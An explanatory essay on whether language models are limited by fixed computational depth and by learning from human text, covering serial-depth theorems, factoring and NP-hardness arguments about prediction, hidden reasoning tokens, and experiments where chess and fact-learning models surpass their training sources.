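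Researchers call the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without producing readable text its opaque serial depth. The idea comes from a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a measure that AI companies could report for their models. In a transformer, the number of layers limits this depth. Recurrent layers can increase it because they pass a state from one token to the next without turning it into text.

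### More steps, lower accuracy

If a single pass can perform only a few dependent steps, accuracy without written reasoning should fall as problems require more steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three older models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen-2.5-32B, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of steps is estimated from the number of equations.

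| Estimated steps | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% |

On easier school problems, the same model's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 54% to 7%. Writing helped about as much when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in these problems, so memorized answers do not explain its benefit. But problems with more equations may also be harder in other ways, and writing lets the model do more computation as well as record results.

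Kurtulush took the idea from Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem on chains of lookups. That theorem cannot explain the decline, however. By Kurtulush's own calculation, it guarantees failure for the smallest of the three models only on prompts of at least 10^(10^34) tokens, while the test prompts had a few thousand at most. (The paper also cites Hahn for the claim that transformers cannot compute parity at any scale, which goes further than Hahn's proof.)

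### Growing inputs and problems of one size

Models' progress on benchmarks without written steps doesn't contradict the theorems about fixed depth. The theorems are about a single network as its input grows, whereas benchmark problems stay the same size while developers keep replacing the network with a new one that may be larger and is often better trained.

For example, a transformer with 40 layers has enough layers to track five objects through a million swaps, even if TC0 and NC1 differ. If such a model fails on a benchmark with lists of 100 swaps, it probably did not learn the solution during training. A later model with the same number of layers could succeed without contradicting any theorem.

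Tests of this kind therefore cannot refute the theorems, because no finite number of tests can establish that a single fixed network succeeds at every input length. Failures on short inputs do not confirm the theorems either, as 8-bit parity shows.

Another example is that frontier models fail to multiply five-digit numbers without written steps. Multiplication is in TC0 because it amounts to adding shifted copies of one number, which constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do. The TC0 bound therefore does not rule out multiplication at any length, and five-digit numbers require a network to handle only one small, fixed size. The models fail well within the proven limits, and better training could increase the length they can handle without any change to the architecture.

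## Does learning to predict human text cap a system at human ability?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but the training objective doesn't limit them to those people's abilities, because predicting the text perfectly would take abilities that the writers lacked. However, training may never produce those abilities, and a system that imitates human text faithfully writes at a human level.

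### The lowest possible loss

Training minimizes log loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives every token its true probability. Suppose that after a certain text the next token is "yes" three times out of four and "no" otherwise. A predictor that gives each of them 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, and giving "yes" its true probability of 75% reduces the loss to 0.81 bits. Raising "yes" to 90% increases the loss to 0.94 bits, because the loss on each "no" is then larger.

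The same holds for whole texts. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write the expected loss as

loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M),

where D is the distribution of real texts and M is the model's distribution. The entropy H(D) is the uncertainty that remains even with the true probabilities, like the 0.81 bits in the example. The KL divergence, the extra loss from using other probabilities, is zero only if the model's probabilities are the true ones.

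These true probabilities depend on everything the text so far implies, including things that are very hard to work out. A text can completely determine its next token even if nobody can tell which token it is.

### Primes before and after their product

Suppose someone picks two random primes, multiplies them, and writes down all three numbers. The LessWrong post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* compares two ways of ordering them:

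- 7907, 7919, 62615533
- 62615533, 7907, 7919

Both lists are equally easy to write, because the writer chooses the primes first in either case. Predicting the first list as well as possible is also easy, because the primes are random and multiplying them gives the product. Predicting the second list that well requires factoring 62615533.

A computer can factor a number of that size instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes. With primes of that size, a perfect predictor would have these losses, in bits:

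| Order | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first | 987 | 987 | 0 |
| Product first | 1,973 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are the same because the lists contain the same information. In the second row, the perfect predictor loses one bit on the second number because the product doesn't determine which of the two primes comes first. A predictor that got nothing from the product would lose about 987 bits there.

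Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tried a small version of this. They trained one transformer to read such texts forwards and another to read them backwards, using 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000. Converted to bits, the losses were:

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, perfect predictor | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
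| Primes first, trained network | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Product first, perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 25.4 |
| Product first, trained network | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 |

The backward network read the product, then the larger prime, then the smaller one. It learned to divide almost perfectly, but it extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. The general difficulty of factoring doesn't explain this failure, because these numbers are small enough that a program could factor them by trying all 9,592 primes below 100,000.

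Mazor and colleagues proved a general version of the example. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose each text consists of 2n bits of a generator's output followed by its n-bit seed. A perfect predictor would have a total loss of only n bits, because the seed determines everything else. For large n, every efficient predictor has a total loss close to 2n bits or more.

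A converse also holds, based on a result from 1989. If no one-way functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then any text that an efficient program can generate also has an efficient predictor with almost the right probabilities. So whether text can be easy to generate yet hard to predict depends on whether one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but proving it would also prove that P differs from NP.

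### Predicting people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the example of primes to make a broader argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Much internet text reports things its authors did not have to predict. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but a reader predicting that section from the description of the method would have to work out how the experiment would turn out.

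To predict a particular person's errors, a system has to know what that person believes and where their reasoning goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress playing an error-prone character, who may reproduce all of the character's mistakes without being likely to make them herself. Some text also took people hours to write, while a model has to predict each word using only a fixed number of layers.

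Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters under the post objected to this wording because the difficulty of a task depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting internet text moderately well takes much less than human ability, as early language models showed. The objection does not apply to the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvements beyond the human level, which the critics accept. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same reasoning against the common view that a predictor cannot surpass the smartest human authors.

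### Text that is easy to check

Not even a superhuman system could reach the lowest possible loss on every kind of text, if some standard assumptions hold. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved this for strings that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One such string is

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄); 1101

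where 1101 means that A₁, A₂ and A₄ are true and A₃ is false. Checking the string is easy, because one only has to insert the values. To predict the first value, however, one has to know what share of the formula's solutions make A₁ true.

Even deciding whether that share is above zero is as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution. Given any formula F with variables numbered from A₂ onwards, we can build a new formula that is true only when A₁ and F are both true or when all the variables, including A₁, are false. The new formula always has a solution, so there is always a correct way to continue the string. But the next token can be 1 exactly when F has a solution. A predictor that could determine whether the probability of a 1 is zero could therefore solve an NP-complete problem, and with it every problem in NP.

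The theorem covers all predictors whose parameters and computing time per token grow only polynomially with the length of the text. It assumes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. More training cannot help, because no suitable parameters exist. Accepting rough estimates doesn't help either, because a predictor that was always within a factor of 1,000 of the true probability could still tell zero from non-zero. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for a case where every string has non-zero probability.

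People cannot solve such formulas efficiently in general either, so this limit has nothing to do with human ability.

### What hidden steps change

A system can write these texts easily if it can first write text hidden from the reader. It can choose two primes there, multiply them, and then show the product followed by the primes. Each visible token is easy to produce because the hidden text already contains the product and the primes.

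The LessWrong post uses Twenty Questions as an example. A model without hidden text has nowhere to record which object it has chosen, so before each reply it has to work out which objects fit all its earlier answers. If "piano" is written in a hidden note, the model only has to answer questions about pianos. A reasoning model's hidden chain of thought can serve as such a note.

Lin and colleagues prove that efficient predictors with hidden tokens can produce exactly the valid strings of any problem in NP. The hidden tokens have to come before the visible ones, because later tokens cannot help produce text that is already written.

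This makes such texts easy to write but doesn't make other people's easy to predict. If a stranger's list begins with a 600-digit product, the primes that the system chose for its own list don't help. Computing the probability of a visible text requires summing over every hidden text that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many. Hidden steps can also give a predictor more time to compute, which helps with text that took its author an hour to produce. But no polynomial number of steps is enough to factor large numbers if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe.

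### What training actually reaches

The arguments so far concern the lowest possible loss, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that we can infer little from this minimum about the loss a particular system will reach. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes limits in principle from empirical ones. The small networks that failed at 8-bit parity are an example of an empirical limit. Malach's claim about AGI also leaves a gap between what is possible in principle and what happens in practice, because it is conditional on having a suitable dataset.

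Hard predictions also make up very little of the loss. Suppose one token in a million is a digit of a prime factor, and learning to factor would lower a model's loss by 3.3 bits on each of those digits. Its average loss would fall by 0.0000033 bits per token. The forward model that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on English had a loss of about 4.2 bits per token, so the reduction would be less than a millionth of the total. Almost any small improvement in grammar or general knowledge would lower the loss more.

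Their comparison of reading directions suggests that such predictions are rare. In the experiment with primes, the network that read the product first had a total loss more than a third higher than the other network. In English, reading backwards instead of forwards raised the loss by only 0.76%. Ordinary text therefore seems to contain few computations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other, or at least few that a network with 405 million parameters can exploit. The gap grew with network size, so larger models might show a bigger one.

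A further objection is that even a perfect predictor's typical output would be no better than the typical text it imitates. If people who write about factoring get the factors wrong half the time, a perfect model of their text will also write wrong factors half the time. Like Yudkowsky's actress, it reproduces its character's mistakes even if it is able to do better. A user could bring out that ability by choosing the right context, such as a list in which all the earlier factors are correct.

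*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves such a cap for a simple case, in which several experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. The model with the lowest loss gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities. If it samples from those probabilities, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

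### Learning good chess from weak players

The result changes if the model chooses the most probable answer instead of sampling. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and make a mistake the other 60%. The table compares the case where each player favours a different mistake with the case where they all favour the same one.

| | Different mistakes | Same mistake |
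|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best move | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of the most common mistake | 20% | 60% |
| Success when sampling | 40% | 40% |
| Success when taking the most probable move | 100% | 0% |

Taking the most probable move amounts to a vote among the players, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps the ones they share.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the rules. They then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always picks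 the most probable token.

| Highest rating in the training games | Result at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No significant improvement on the players |

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's top move in 30% of positions, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves until they make a serious mistake, and that a vote removes many of those mistakes.

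The third network probably failed to improve because its training games were less varied. Higher-rated players chose more similar moves in common positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. They say their experiment shows the removal of errors, with no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

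### Combining what different people know

A system can also surpass each of its sources by combining their knowledge. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

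When the experts' errors were independent, voting let the model get more than 80% of the facts right with 100 experts who each knew only 20%. The model could also do well when non-experts shared the same misconceptions, provided that people wrote mostly about what they knew. It became almost perfect when trained on many such specialists, even though each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The mathematical condition is that experts who write more about a subject also tend to be better at it.

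The hardest test used questions that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another might know that town's mayor. The model had to name the mayor of the person's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of such questions right, while a simple guess based on common answers got 20%. Describing the individual facts in more varied words raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the town first, so that each step was something at least one expert knew, raised it above 60%.

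All these gains come from facts already in the training data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", where a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do.

### The mathematics of 2026

The clearest cases of discovery come from mathematical research. An unreleased OpenAI model proved that L = BPL, and Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Both questions had been open for decades. A vote among mathematicians could not have produced these proofs, because no mathematician had one. The proofs show that a system that writes one token at a time and began by learning from human text can go beyond what people have worked out.

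They do not show how far prediction alone would have taken it, because developers also train such systems by reward and run them with search or with many agents at once. Reward training makes successful attempts more common, as in the parity experiment, and search can find a rare success without changing the predictor. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some statement once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 3,000 attempts and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof.

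A test of what prediction alone can do requires a model that learned only from human text, without reward training or search. The chess networks meet those conditions, and they surpassed the players whose games they learned from by making fewer of the same mistakes.
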